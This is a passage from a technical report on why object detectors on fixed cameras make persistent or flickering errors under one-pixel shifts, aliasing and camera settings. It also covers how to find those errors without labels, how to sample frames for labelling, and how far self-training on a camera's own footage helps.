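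### When new pixels enter at the border

Many later remedies assume cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other. When a camera turns slightly, the image instead loses a strip of the scene on one side and gains a new strip on the other. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this more realistic kind of shift by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel image. They used 1,000 images in which the main object stayed fully visible in every crop.

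They checked whether the shift changed the predicted category, and whether it changed the network's internal description of the image enough to matter. For the second test, they used the description to find the most similar image among 1,300 others of the same category, and checked whether the shift changed which image that was. The table shows the results for shifts of one pixel.

| Network | Category changes, random shift | Category changes, worst shift | Most similar image changes, worst shift |
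|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

The internal descriptions produced by OpenCLIP and DINOv2 still changed for around 40 per cent of images, even though both models were trained on very large image collections. That figure overstates the problem, because many of the 1,300 images may be almost equally similar, so a tiny change can reorder them. A random one-pixel shift changed the category DINOv2 assigned for only one image in 40.

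AFC, from *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023), is built to give exactly the same output after any cyclic shift. Under realistic shifts it was still the most stable, but not perfectly stable, because its guarantee doesn't cover new pixels at the border.

Shifman and Weiss's own remedy works on the picture and leaves the network alone. A fixed formula scores every possible 140-pixel crop, and the classifier receives only the crop with the highest score. After a small shift the same crop usually still wins, so the classifier receives exactly the same pixels. If the formula is equally likely to pick any crop, the chance that an image n pixels wide keeps its k-pixel crop under every shift of up to Δ pixels is at least

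((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

For n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this gives (83/87)², or 91 per cent. In practice, the method reduced the share of images for which some one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's category from 6.6 to 1.2 per cent, but it also reduced accuracy from 84.1 to 82.4 per cent. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the guarantee drops to 42 per cent. The method covers only whole-pixel shifts, and it suits a classifier better than a detector on a street camera, which would miss cars outside the chosen crop.

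### The one-pixel test on detectors

To shift COCO images without cropping them, Manfredi and Wang placed each one on a black background one pixel wider and taller than the image, which allows four positions. They ran three COCO-trained detectors on all four versions: the anchor-based RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, and CenterNet, which has no anchors and looks for the centre points of objects.

To measure the variation, they looked for the highest and lowest AP50 they could get by choosing one of the four positions for each image. AP ranks the boxes from all images together, so the best choice for one image depends on the choices for the others. Trying every combination for COCO's 5,000 validation images would take 2^10,000 calculations. Instead, they went through the images one at a time, keeping the position that gave the highest AP50 with the other images unchanged, and then did the same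 for the lowest. One pass takes 20,000 calculations, and further passes changed the result by less than 1 per cent.

| Detector | AP50, unshifted | Lowest AP50 | Highest AP50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

The gaps are as large as the differences between the detectors. In one published example, RetinaNet labelled the same animal as an elephant in one version of the picture and as a cow in another.

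The difference of five to eight points is between the best- and worst-scoring versions of every image, which the test picks using the human labels. Shifts in camera footage aren't selected this way. The unshifted score lies roughly in the middle, so a random one-pixel shift should leave the average about where it was. The result shows that individual detections are unstable, but it doesn't measure how many boxes appear or disappear.

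On a sample of 100 images, RetinaNet's AP50 gap grew from 6.2 points with a maximum shift of one pixel to 11.5 with three, 16.7 with seven and 21.5 with fifteen. Some of this growth comes from the test itself, because a maximum shift of fifteen pixels gives 256 versions of each image instead of the four given by one pixel. More versions make an extreme result more likely, even if a long shift is no more harmful than a short one.

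The gaps were smaller in plain AP, at 2.2 to 3.4 points, but plain AP also changes when boxes move by amounts that hardly matter. Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, moved a detector's finished boxes by one pixel and changed nothing else. AP fell by 8.4 per cent overall and by 23.1 per cent for small objects. Such movements affect AP50 much less, so the AP50 gaps are better evidence that the detectors gained and lost objects or changed their scores.

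### Where small changes become large ones

Aliasing changes the features slightly, and several later steps in a detector can turn that small change into a missing box. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

In a YOLO-type detector, a detection can depend on which grid cell contains the object's centre. If the cells are 8 pixels wide and a pedestrian's centre is 63.5 pixels from the left edge, it lies in the eighth cell. After a one-pixel shift to the right, it lies in the ninth. The detection now depends on a high score from the ninth cell, which is computed using features from a slightly different patch of the picture.

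Anchors create a similar boundary during training. If an anchor 32 pixels wide is 10 pixels to the side of an object of the same size, their IoU is 22/42, or 0.52. At 11 pixels, the IoU is 21/43, or 0.49. If the training rule requires an IoU of at least 0.5, it labels the first anchor "object" and the second "background", although the two pictures are practically the same. Manfredi and Wang suggest that this kind of abrupt change is one reason for the instability.

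A confidence threshold of 0.5 removes a box when its score drops from 0.51 to 0.49. Duplicate removal can also magnify a small change. If two boxes on a car score 0.60 and 0.59, a slight change can reverse their order, so the detector keeps the other box and the reported position jumps. If their IoU falls from just above the suppression limit to just below it, the detector keeps both boxes and reports two cars. CenterNet replaces the usual suppression with a simpler search for local peaks, which Manfredi and Wang suspect is worse at keeping the best box. This might help explain why CenterNet had the largest gap.

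*Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* (2022) reports that shifting an image by one pixel could strongly change text detection results. Common errors were false positives and text split into several boxes.

Convolutional networks usually surround the image with zeros so that their filters can be applied at the border, and a network can also use these zeros to work out where an object is in the picture. A shift then changes the object's apparent location as well as its alignment with the grid.

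### Transformers and their patches

Transformers skip values too, in one large step. A typical transformer cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. This is a convolution that keeps only every sixteenth position. When the picture shifts one pixel to the right, every patch loses its last column of pixels and gains a new first column.

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) identifies two further causes. Many transformers add a position code to each patch, so the same content has different numbers after it moves. Ordinary attention also responds unevenly to shifts smaller than a patch, because these shifts change the contents of the patches it compares, and it then exaggerates the differences between the results.

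One classifier blurs before each reduction, uses a different form of attention and has no position codes. The table shows how often networks of the same size gave the same answer after a random cyclic shift. The middle row is an earlier remedy that selects its grid to follow the picture.

| Small XCiT transformer | Accuracy | Same answer, whole-pixel shift | Same answer, half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
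| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| Grid that follows the picture | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Alias-free version | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

Shifts of less than a pixel matter for cameras because when a program shrinks a 1920-pixel frame to 640 pixels, a one-pixel shift in the original becomes a third of a pixel at the detector's input. A remedy that works only for whole-pixel shifts would often fail to apply. The alias-free version handles both whole and fractional shifts, but it needs more computation, and Michaeli and Soudry tested it only as a classifier.

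### How much of the instability can be repaired?

Manfredi and Wang retrained two detectors with BlurPool in their backbones. Faster R-CNN's AP50 gap fell from 6.4 to 4.6 points, and its AP barely changed. RetinaNet's AP gap fell from 2.2 to 1.4 points, but its AP on unshifted images also fell, from 36.5 to 35.2. Manfredi and Wang report an overall improvement of about 30 per cent, but their AP50 figures for the retrained RetinaNet are inconsistent. The stated gap is 3.4 points, while the lowest and highest scores, 51.4 and 58.6, are 7.2 points apart, which would mean the gap grew.

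*Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) describes a more elaborate filter that adapts its blur to the content, so it keeps more of the edges. It did better in a related test, which used a network that draws both boxes and outlines on COCO images. Agreement between the boxes from two overlapping crops rose by 4.7 points, and accuracy also rose.

Manfredi and Wang also tried a finer output grid. CenterNet normally searches for centre points on a grid four times coarser than the image, and they added layers that raised it to full resolution. The AP50 gap shrank only from 8.1 to 7.6, and AP fell by 1.2 points. The coarse output grid is therefore probably not the main cause in CenterNet. The backbone could still contribute, since the added layers can't restore detail that earlier layers have already distorted.

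Varied training positions don't seem to be enough either. CenterNet was the only one of the three detectors trained with extensive random cropping and similar changes, yet it had the largest gap. This is weak evidence, because CenterNet also has a different backbone and removes duplicate detections differently. On DOTA's aerial images, where no photographer has centred the objects, retrained versions of the three detectors still had gaps of 4.8 to 5.8 points.

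The last option is to combine the differing detections from shifted copies of an image. Manfredi and Wang ran each detector on all four shifted versions, moved the boxes back into place and merged them with non-maximum suppression. This raised AP by 0.2 points for RetinaNet, 0.8 for Faster R-CNN and 1.0 for CenterNet, but took four times as much computation.

### What this means for a fixed camera

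A search found no one-pixel test of this kind for YOLO11, YOLO26 or RF-DETR. These detectors still use coarse grids or patches, so they are probably sensitive to small shifts too, but the published figures don't show how sensitive.

The closest recent experiment is reassuring, though it measured decisions about when to record, which are much coarser than individual detections. Alve and Siddique (2024), in *Smart Surveillance*, used the smallest YOLO11 model to decide when a fixed camera should record. To imitate a shaking camera, they shifted each frame from seven scenes randomly by up to 4 pixels. The detector-based triggers still caught at least 97.7 per cent of the frames in which something happened, and stored less than 29 per cent of the empty ones. A trigger that compared successive frames pixel by pixel stored every empty frame, because the shaking made everything appear to move.

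Such a trigger needs only one confident box anywhere in the picture, and the recorder also keeps the second before each detection and the two seconds after it. A pedestrian could vanish for several frames, or one of five cars could go missing throughout, without affecting the result. The experiment shows that a detector can still register that someone is there when the camera shakes, but not that it can count the people present.

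A very small camera movement can shift the picture. With a lens that covers 90 degrees across 1920 pixels, a turn of 0.06 degrees moves the middle of the picture by one pixel. If the camera is 10 cm long and pivots at its base, that turn moves its front end by a tenth of a millimetre. Wind or a passing lorry could plausibly move it that far.

When a camera stays perfectly still, a parked car keeps the same alignment with the detector's grid in every frame. If the detector handles that alignment badly, it could miss the car for hours, even though it would find the same car a few pixels to the left. This follows from the mechanism, but none of these studies tested it.

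Software can counteract vibration by lining up each frame with a reference picture before detection, much as Shifman and Weiss's method keeps selecting the same crop. Shifting a frame by a fraction of a pixel requires interpolation, which blurs it slightly, so the correction would need testing on the specific camera.

Changes to the settings can shift the picture permanently. Cropping ten pixels off the left edge moves the whole scene on the grid, and a new input size changes the alignment and size of every object. A threshold chosen before such a change may no longer suit the objects that scored close to it. When the detector runs on tiles at full resolution, moving a tile by 32 pixels should preserve the alignment with all three YOLO grids, except for effects at the tile's border, but moving it by 10 pixels would not.

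## Why do some errors persist while others flicker, and how can both be found?

A detector produces the same output every time it receives the same frame. On a fixed camera, an error can therefore last as long as its cause stays in view, whether that is a dustbin, a deep shadow or a car parked in a bad position on the detector's grid. Other errors flicker, usually because an object's score is close to the threshold and tiny differences between frames push it above or below. A program can find flicker fairly easily because neighbouring frames give contradictory results. Errors that stay the same for hours are harder to find, and some are found only when a person labels a few frames.

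### One post and a thousand cameras

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cameras at 5 frames per second, or 18,000 frames an hour each. If every camera produces a false positive in a random 0.1 per cent of its frames, that makes 18 an hour per camera and 18,000 across the company. Now suppose that 999 cameras produce no errors, but on the last one the detector mistakes a post for a person in every frame, which also makes 18,000 false positives an hour. The average is 18 per camera in both cases, but in the second case they all come from one camera, which is unusable.

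A common remedy is to accept a box only if it appears in two frames in a row. If errors are independent between frames and each frame has a 0.001 chance of one, the chance of two in a row is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

| False positives an hour, all cameras | Every box counts | Two frames in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors on every camera | 18,000 | about 18 |
| One post on one camera | 18,000 | about 18,000 |

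In real footage, this rule would remove fewer of the random errors, because similar frames tend to produce the same mistake. It removes none of the false positives caused by the post. But once someone notices the post, a simple rule that ignores person boxes closely matching its outline removes all 18,000, so error counts for each camera are more useful than the average.

An error can also recur without being visible all the time. A detector might lose every person for a second or two as they walk past a dark doorway, and low sun can cause the same false positive every clear afternoon.

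### What 10,000 frames are worth

Recurring errors make a large test set less informative than it looks. Survey statisticians describe this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of frames from each camera, and ρ is the within-camera correlation. ρ is 0 if frames from one camera are no more alike in their errors than frames from different cameras, and 1 if all frames from a camera give the same result. Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the number of independent frames that would be equally informative.

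With 10 cameras, 1,000 frames from each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7. The 10,000 frames are therefore worth about 33 independent ones.

| Cameras | Frames from each | Total frames | Worth, in independent frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 33 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 326 |

Labelling a hundred times as many frames from the same ten cameras raises the effective sample size only from 27 to 33 independent frames, and no number of frames from those cameras can raise it above 10/0.3, or 33.3. If a fifth of all frames contain an error, 10,000 independent frames would estimate that share with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. With 33 independent frames, the standard error is about 7 points, which is too large to tell most detectors apart.

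The correlation of 0.3 is only an example, as a search found no measured value for detector errors on fixed cameras. Camera-trap data show how image counts can overstate the amount of independent data. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026) analyses 104,464 images from North Carolina, where each trigger produced five photographs about a second apart. The images form 17,471 sequences from 2,766 camera placements, an average of about six images per sequence and 38 per placement.

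The design effect applies to conclusions about cameras in general. Someone who cares about a single camera doesn't need footage from others, but its successive frames are still too similar to count separately. If errors in neighbouring frames have a correlation r, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further frame, then n frames are worth about

n × (1 − r)/(1 + r)

With r = 0.99, the 18,000 frames from one hour are worth about 90.

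### Why a score near the threshold flickers

Whether an error persists or flickers depends on how far the score is from the threshold and how much it varies between frames. In the example below, the threshold is 0.5 and scores vary around their usual value with a standard deviation of 0.03. Averaging the scores over ten frames reduces the standard deviation to about 0.0095 if the variation is independent between frames.

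| Object | Usual score | Frames with a box | After averaging ten frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post mistaken for a person | 0.62 | practically all | practically all |
| Half-hidden pedestrian | 0.51 | 63% | 85% |
| Bush mistaken for a person | 0.47 | 16% | 0.1% |
| Car in deep shade | 0.35 | practically none | practically none |

Averaging helps with the pedestrian and the bush, whose scores are near the threshold, but not with the post or the car, whose usual scores are on the wrong side of it. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 would let the detector find the car intermittently, but it would also turn the bush into a permanent false positive.

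### How common is flicker?

Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues (2021), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, tested how much results change between frames that look alike. From each video they picked a random frame and up to ten frames on either side (about 0.3 seconds in each direction). People then compared each neighbour with the chosen frame and discarded neighbours that showed significant movement, blur or background change. For the detection test, this left 1,109 chosen frames and 21,070 similar neighbours.

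They scored each detector twice, first on the chosen frames and then on the neighbour that gave the worst result for each one.

| Detector | mAP, chosen frame | mAP, worst neighbour | Loss | Loss when categories don't count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 | 12.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 63.1 | 50.6 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 79.4 | 63.7 | 15.7 | 10.6 |

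R-FCN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, was tested on a different set of videos, so its scores aren't comparable with the others. The median loss was 14 points. Most of that loss remained when any box in the right place counted as correct, regardless of its category, so the detectors were missing objects or placing boxes badly as well as confusing categories.

The test overstates how often a typical frame goes wrong, because it uses the worst of about 20 neighbouring frames. If a detector failed at random in 1 per cent of frames, 18 per cent of groups of 20 would contain at least one failure. The 14-point loss therefore doesn't mean that 14 per cent of detections flicker.

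Shankar and colleagues also checked two other explanations using an image classifier. Human review of the frame pairs reduced the classifier's loss only from 16.2 to 14.4 points, so obvious changes between frames explain little of it. Compression is harder to rule out. Leaving out frames that the encoder had built from earlier ones reduced the loss from 14.6 to 10.2 points, but only 415 of the 1,109 chosen frames remained in that comparison. They conclude that compression isn't the main cause.

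Newer detectors flicker too. *ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) tested YOLO11x, YOLO26x and RF-DETR-Large on 200 dashcam clips with a threshold of 0.5. A tracking program predicted where each known object should be in the next frame. In 61 per cent of the frames that YOLO26x processed, at least one object it had recently detected with confidence had no matching box. The figure was 56 per cent for the other two detectors.

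These figures are shares of frames, not of objects. If a street scene contains ten objects and each goes missing 10 per cent of the time, 65 per cent of frames will lack at least one. Some objects were also hidden from view, and a lot can change between frames when a moving car records 5 per second.

The full system, which filled gaps with predicted boxes and skipped the detector on about a fifth of frames to save energy, raised YOLO26x's AP50 from 60.9 to 61.7 but lowered the scores of the other two detectors by about 0.5 and 1.2 points. The system gave each object predicted boxes for at most two processed frames in a row. Allowing five or eight reduced accuracy because boxes remained after their objects had gone.

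### When the camera changes the picture

Most of this evidence comes from moving scenes or moving cameras. In *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022) pointed fixed security cameras at a motionless arrangement of model cars and people, then ran a YOLOv5 detector on the frames. The number of correct detections still varied.

Their measure F2 divides the change between two successive frames by the number of objects present:

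F2 = |TP(i) − TP(i + 1)| / average number of objects in the two frames

TP(i) is the number of correct detections in frame i. A similar measure, F10, uses the difference between the highest and lowest counts in ten successive frames. The table shows the largest values as possible causes were removed one by one.

| Set-up | Largest F2 | Largest F10 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed video, fluorescent light | 17.4% | 19.0% |
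| No compression, fluorescent light | 13.0% | 17.4% |
| No compression, flicker-free light | 8.7% | 13.0% |

Nearly all these percentages are multiples of 1/23, so the scene probably contained 23 objects. If so, the largest jump shrank from four objects to two. The table lists maximum values, so a single pair of frames can determine each F2 figure.

Paul and colleagues attribute much of the remaining fluctuation to the camera's automatic settings. A video camera keeps adjusting its exposure time and amplification to produce a pleasant picture, which slightly alters the pixels. When they reduced the camera's maximum exposure time from 1/4 to 1/120 of a second, the largest F2 fell from 13.0 to 8.7 per cent. Two cameras filming the same scene under controlled conditions had maximum F2 values of 13.1 and 4.4 per cent.

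This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The camera didn't provide its exposure for each frame, so the researchers couldn't match the adjustments to the errors. Random sensor noise also changes every frame, and they didn't test its effect separately. For an installer, limiting the camera's automatic adjustments is still worth trying, although a shorter exposure makes night images noisier.

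F2 also does not measure stable errors. It is zero if a detector misses the same five model cars in every frame, or if it loses one car just as it recovers another. In a separate test on largely static street video, all the detectors found fewer objects than were present, so they had lasting misses as well as fluctuations.

Flicker matters most when a program counts objects over time. A tracking program that loses a pedestrian for one frame may treat the next detection as a new person. On a street video with 29 objects to follow, Paul and colleagues' tracker produced 157 tracks from YOLOv5's boxes. After they retrained the last part of the detector on other video footage, the tracker produced 94. This removed about half of the surplus tracks, but a traffic count based on the remaining tracks would still be more than three times the true number.

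### Finding errors without labels

Several checks can find likely errors without labeled footage by comparing boxes with one another. Each check is useful for different errors.

| Check | What it can find | What it leaves undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes that never move | recurring false positives on posts, rocks and branches | missed objects, false positives that move |
| Gaps in tracks | brief misses | objects that never get a box |
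| Boxes that appear only briefly | flickering false positives | stable false positives |
| Impossible arrangements | duplicates, boxes of an implausible size | wrong boxes that look plausible |
| Two detectors | errors that only one of them makes | errors they share |
| Altered copies of a frame | scores near the threshold, bad grid positions | errors that survive the alteration |

Boxes that never move are simple to find with a fixed camera. A program collects all the boxes from a day or more, groups those that cover almost the same area, and counts the boxes in each group. Someone then looks at one picture from each group, so a post that produced 18,000 boxes in an hour only has to be checked once.

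Wildlife researchers have used this method for years. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) describes an animal detector that processed 4.8 million images from Idaho and sometimes mistook branches and rocks for animals. Removing boxes that stayed in the same position for many frames in a row reduced these errors. MegaDetector's *postprocessing.repeat_detection_elimination package* serves the same purpose, though according to its documentation, users should read the guide first because the method is less magical than it may seem. Such checks are still needed, since Microsoft's documentation for MegaDetector still lists vegetation and lighting artefacts as sources of false positives at the usual thresholds.

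On a street, a filter that removes stationary boxes can delete real objects, such as a parked car or a person waiting at a bus stop. Watching for longer helps to tell these from a falsely detected post, because the car or person eventually leaves. Even then, the filter should ignore only boxes that closely match the post's box, or it may also delete a person standing beside the post.

If an object has a box in one frame, none in the next and another in the frame after that, the detector probably missed it in the middle frame. In *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018), people checked 300 randomly chosen gaps like this. About 94 per cent of the face gaps and 83 per cent of the pedestrian gaps were real misses. Something passing briefly in front of the object can also cause a gap.

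On a fixed camera, it would also help to plot the gaps on a picture of the scene. Gaps behind a lamp post are expected, but many gaps in front of a fully visible doorway suggest a recurring error. Tracks that begin in the middle of the road are also suspicious, because people and cars normally enter from the edge of the picture, a doorway or a parking space. These clues can reveal an area where the detector misses everyone, as long as it detects them elsewhere.

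Tracking can't remove a stable false positive. A rock that gets a box in every frame produces an unusually smooth track. *MammAlps* (2025), a set of videos of wild mammals from fixed cameras in the Swiss Alps, first discarded videos with fewer than two confident animal detections. It then linked the remaining boxes into tracks, but still had to remove false tracks, such as one for a rock.

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) turns expectations about what should happen into small programs called model assertions. An assertion takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a number, where 0 means no suspected error and higher numbers mean more serious ones. For video, the user sets a time window, and an object may appear or disappear only once within it. With a one-second window, a car whose box vanishes for a fifth of a second triggers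 the "flicker" assertion, and a box that appears and quickly vanishes triggers "appear". Three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily trigger a third assertion, "multibox".

They ran a COCO-trained detector called SSD on night-time street video and manually checked 50 random cases flagged by each assertion.

| Assertion | Flagged cases with a detector error |
|---|---|
| Flicker | 96% |
| Appear | 88% |
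| Multibox | 100% |

The remaining flicker and appear cases came from mistakes in linking boxes between frames. These percentages measure the share of flagged cases that were errors, but not how many errors the assertions missed. They are also rough, because each is based on only 50 cases. Even the 100 per cent result is compatible with a true rate of about 93 per cent.

Some of the flagged errors had higher confidence scores than 94 per cent of all boxes, so someone who reviewed only low-scoring boxes would have missed them. Kang and colleagues did not use the flicker assertion on driving footage at two frames per second, because too much could happen between frames. They also used corrected boxes as pseudo-labels for further training.

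Consistency checks such as flicker and appear miss any error that stays the same from frame to frame. A single-frame rule such as multibox can catch a persistent duplicate box because it doesn't depend on change. An installer could add similar rules for a known scene. If people beside a certain wall are always about 90 pixels tall, a person box 250 pixels tall at that spot is probably wrong. But this rule would miss a post mistaken for a person if the post were about as tall as one.

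**Disagreement between detectors.** To find errors, Kang and colleagues compared boxes from a car's camera with boxes from its lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In 49 of 50 flagged disagreements, at least one of the two models was wrong, though the check doesn't identify which.

Two detectors trained on COCO are likely to share more errors than a camera and a lidar system. Suppose each detector misses 20 per cent of objects. If their misses are independent, they disagree about 32 per cent of objects and both miss 4 per cent. If they share most of their misses, they might disagree about only 10 per cent and both miss 15 per cent. Less disagreement can therefore mean more undetected errors. Pairing a street detector with one of a different design, trained on different images, should help, though a search found no measurement of how much this helps on fixed cameras.

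Running the same detector on shifted, mirrored or enlarged copies of a frame and comparing the boxes can also expose errors. Shifting the frame may reveal a parked car that the detector missed because of where it fell on the detector's grid, and enlarging it may reveal distant pedestrians. Neither is likely to expose the error when a post looks like a person at any size or position. A search found no tests of this method on fixed cameras, so its success rate there is unknown.

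### Searching with generated scenes

All these checks depend on what the camera happens to record. A rare combination, such as a sports car half hidden behind another car in snow, may not occur for months. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) used an image generator to create such combinations.

The researchers made 1,200 street scenes with two cars, varying the cars' type, colour, size, position and angle as well as the road and background. To separate lasting errors from chance, they generated nine images of each scene with different random details. For each image they took the highest "car" score of any box that fitted the target car well enough, then used the median of the nine scores. At least five of the nine images must have low scores for the median to be low, so one or two badly generated images can't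 produce an apparent error.

Their measure, the Mean Median Score, subtracts this median from 1 and averages the result over the scenes. Lower values are better, despite the name. The table shows it as a percentage for boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Detector | AP on COCO | Mean Median Score |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, newer version | 46.7 | 11.2 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 |
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 |
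| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 |

YOLOv5x6 has the highest AP on COCO but comes third here. Boreiko and colleagues take this as a reason to measure how detectors perform on their weakest groups of images as well as on average. Sports cars were the hardest type for four of the five detectors. YOLOv5x6 labelled one partly hidden sports car on a snowy street as a boat. The Faster R-CNN made the same mistake with a black sports car near a lake, but recognised the car when the researchers changed its colour.

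The ranking may not reflect how many cars each detector misses, because some detectors may give lower scores in general. A detector that gave every car a score of 0.685 would have a Mean Median Score of 31.5 per cent, yet it would miss none of them at a threshold of 0.5. Counting the scenes in which the median falls below each detector's chosen threshold would separate low scores from misses.

Generated images may also cause errors that real ones don't. To check this, the researchers cut cars out of real photographs and moved one in front of another in 600 images. Covering more of a car affected the detectors similarly in real and generated images, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. The check was limited to side views and partly hidden cars, and all the scenes show cars from near street level. The method would need new views from above to apply to a camera on a mast.

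### Choosing frames for people to label

Labelled frames are still needed to measure accuracy and to find objects the detector never boxes. Which frames are best to label depends on whether the result should describe many cameras or one.

When there are many cameras, labeling a few frames from each is usually better than labeling many frames from a handful. Drawing frames at random from the whole archive can give busy cameras too much weight. The full camera-trap collection that Beery and colleagues drew on has 243,187 images from 140 locations, and they note that the images are unevenly distributed across locations. Choosing cameras first and then frames within each camera avoids this imbalance.

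Adding a camera also costs time, for example to learn what is visible and agree on labelling rules. If this costs as much as labelling k frames, the most efficient number of frames per camera is about

√(k × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3 and k = 10, that is about five frames per camera, so a set of 200 labelled frames would cover 40 cameras. This set can describe the cameras as a group, but five frames give little information about any one of them. Cameras with unusual box counts or many flagged errors therefore need a closer look.

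For a single camera, the frames should cover the whole day. Suppose the sun causes an error for one hour each afternoon. Twenty-four frames from one minute would almost certainly miss it. Twenty-four frames picked at random from the whole day have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one from that hour. Taking one frame at a random moment in every clock hour raises the chance to between 75 and 100 per cent, depending on how the error lines up with the clock. Repeating this on several days, including wet days and weekends, improves the chance further.

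The average must then reflect what the user wants to know. In this example, a detector misses more people as it gets darker.

| Period | Share of the day | Share of people | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Dusk and dawn | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Night | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Weighting the miss rates by the number of people gives 15 per cent, which is the right figure for a pedestrian counter. Weighting them by time gives 24 per cent. For detecting intruders, the night-time miss rate of 40 per cent matters most.

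Frames flagged by automatic checks are good for finding errors, but they would distort an average if someone simply added them to a random sample. Labelling some flagged and some unflagged frames avoids this and also shows how many errors the checks miss. Suppose the checks flag 5 per cent of frames. People label 100 flagged frames and find errors in 50, then label 100 unflagged frames and find errors in 4. Pooling all 200 gives an error rate of 27 per cent. Weighted correctly, it is

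0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.063

or 6.3 per cent. Flagged frames account for only 2.5 of those 6.3 points, so the checks missed about 60 per cent of the frames with errors. That estimate is rough because it depends on just four unflagged errors, and more labelling should therefore go to the unflagged frames.

People labelling these frames should draw their boxes before seeing the detector's output. Otherwise they may accept its box around a post that looks like a person, or overlook a shaded car that the detector missed.

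## How far does adapting a detector to its camera remove the errors?

Further training on a camera's own footage can recover some of the objects that a general detector misses, even without labeled frames. On the 100 cameras of Scenes100, the better methods raised average AP by about 2 to 13 points, depending on the detector and the source of the training boxes. The crudest method lowered it by up to 11.7 points. Adaptation is least suited to removing persistent false positives, because a post that the detector mistakes for a person in every frame also becomes a training example of a person in every frame.

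### Training on the detector's own boxes

Most scene adaptation relies on self-training. The base detector runs on unlabelled video from the camera, and the boxes it predicts with confidence above a threshold become pseudo-labels. The detector then trains on these boxes as if people had drawn them, and treats everything outside them as background.

A simple calculation shows what this does to errors. Many detectors learn their scores by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a region with label y (1 for an object, 0 for background) and score p, the loss is

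−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If nearly identical regions are labeled 1 in a share q of the frames, the average loss is lowest at p = q. The table applies this to the four objects from the earlier explanation of flicker, again with a threshold of 0.5.

| Object | Usual score | Frames with a pseudo-label | Score after ideal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post mistaken for a person | 0.62 | practically all | close to 1 |
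| Half-hidden pedestrian | 0.51 | 63% | 0.63 |
| Bush mistaken for a person | 0.47 | 16% | 0.16 |
| Car in deep shade | 0.35 | practically none | close to 0 |

Self-training helps with the pedestrian and the bush but worsens the errors on the post and the car. The post becomes a more confident false positive, and the missed car becomes harder to recover by lowering the confidence threshold.

Real training is less extreme because the detector also learns from other objects. Training on clear views of cars in the sun may raise the detector's score for the car in the shade. If this effect is too weak, the missed car needs a pseudo-label from another source.

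### Using a tracker to find missed objects

*Automatic adaptation of object detectors to new domains using self-training* (RoyChowdhury, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2019) uses a tracking program to produce training labels. When the detector loses a face for a few frames, the tracker supplies the missing boxes. The program also discards tracks shorter than ten frames, which removes brief false positives but not persistent ones, such as a post that the detector keeps mistaking for a person.

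They also softened the pseudo-labels, so that a wrong one would do less damage. Instead of 1, an object gets the label

λs + (1 − λ)

where s is the detector's original score, or the threshold if only the tracker found the object. With λ = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, a box that scored 0.78 gets the label 0.85, and a box from the tracker gets 0.65.

Adaptation was tested on two tasks. The first was detecting faces in surveillance video with a detector trained on web photographs. The second was detecting pedestrians at night and in bad weather with a detector trained on clear daytime driving images. The table shows AP50.

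| Training on the new footage | Faces | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| Confident boxes only | 17.3 | 26.2 |
| Tracker's additional boxes only | 11.7 | 26.3 |
| Both | 17.3 | 27.1 |
| Both, softened (best λ) | 20.8 | 28.6 |
| Best adversarial method | 22.2 | 23.7 |

Adversarial methods, in the last row, train the detector to produce features that a second network cannot use to distinguish source images from target images.

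Tracking added about one point for pedestrians and almost nothing for faces, where softening the labels helped much more. The face detector still found few of the faces after adaptation. Neither test measures the effect of a fixed view alone, because the driving cameras moved and some of the surveillance footage was shaky.

### Zhang and Hoai's method

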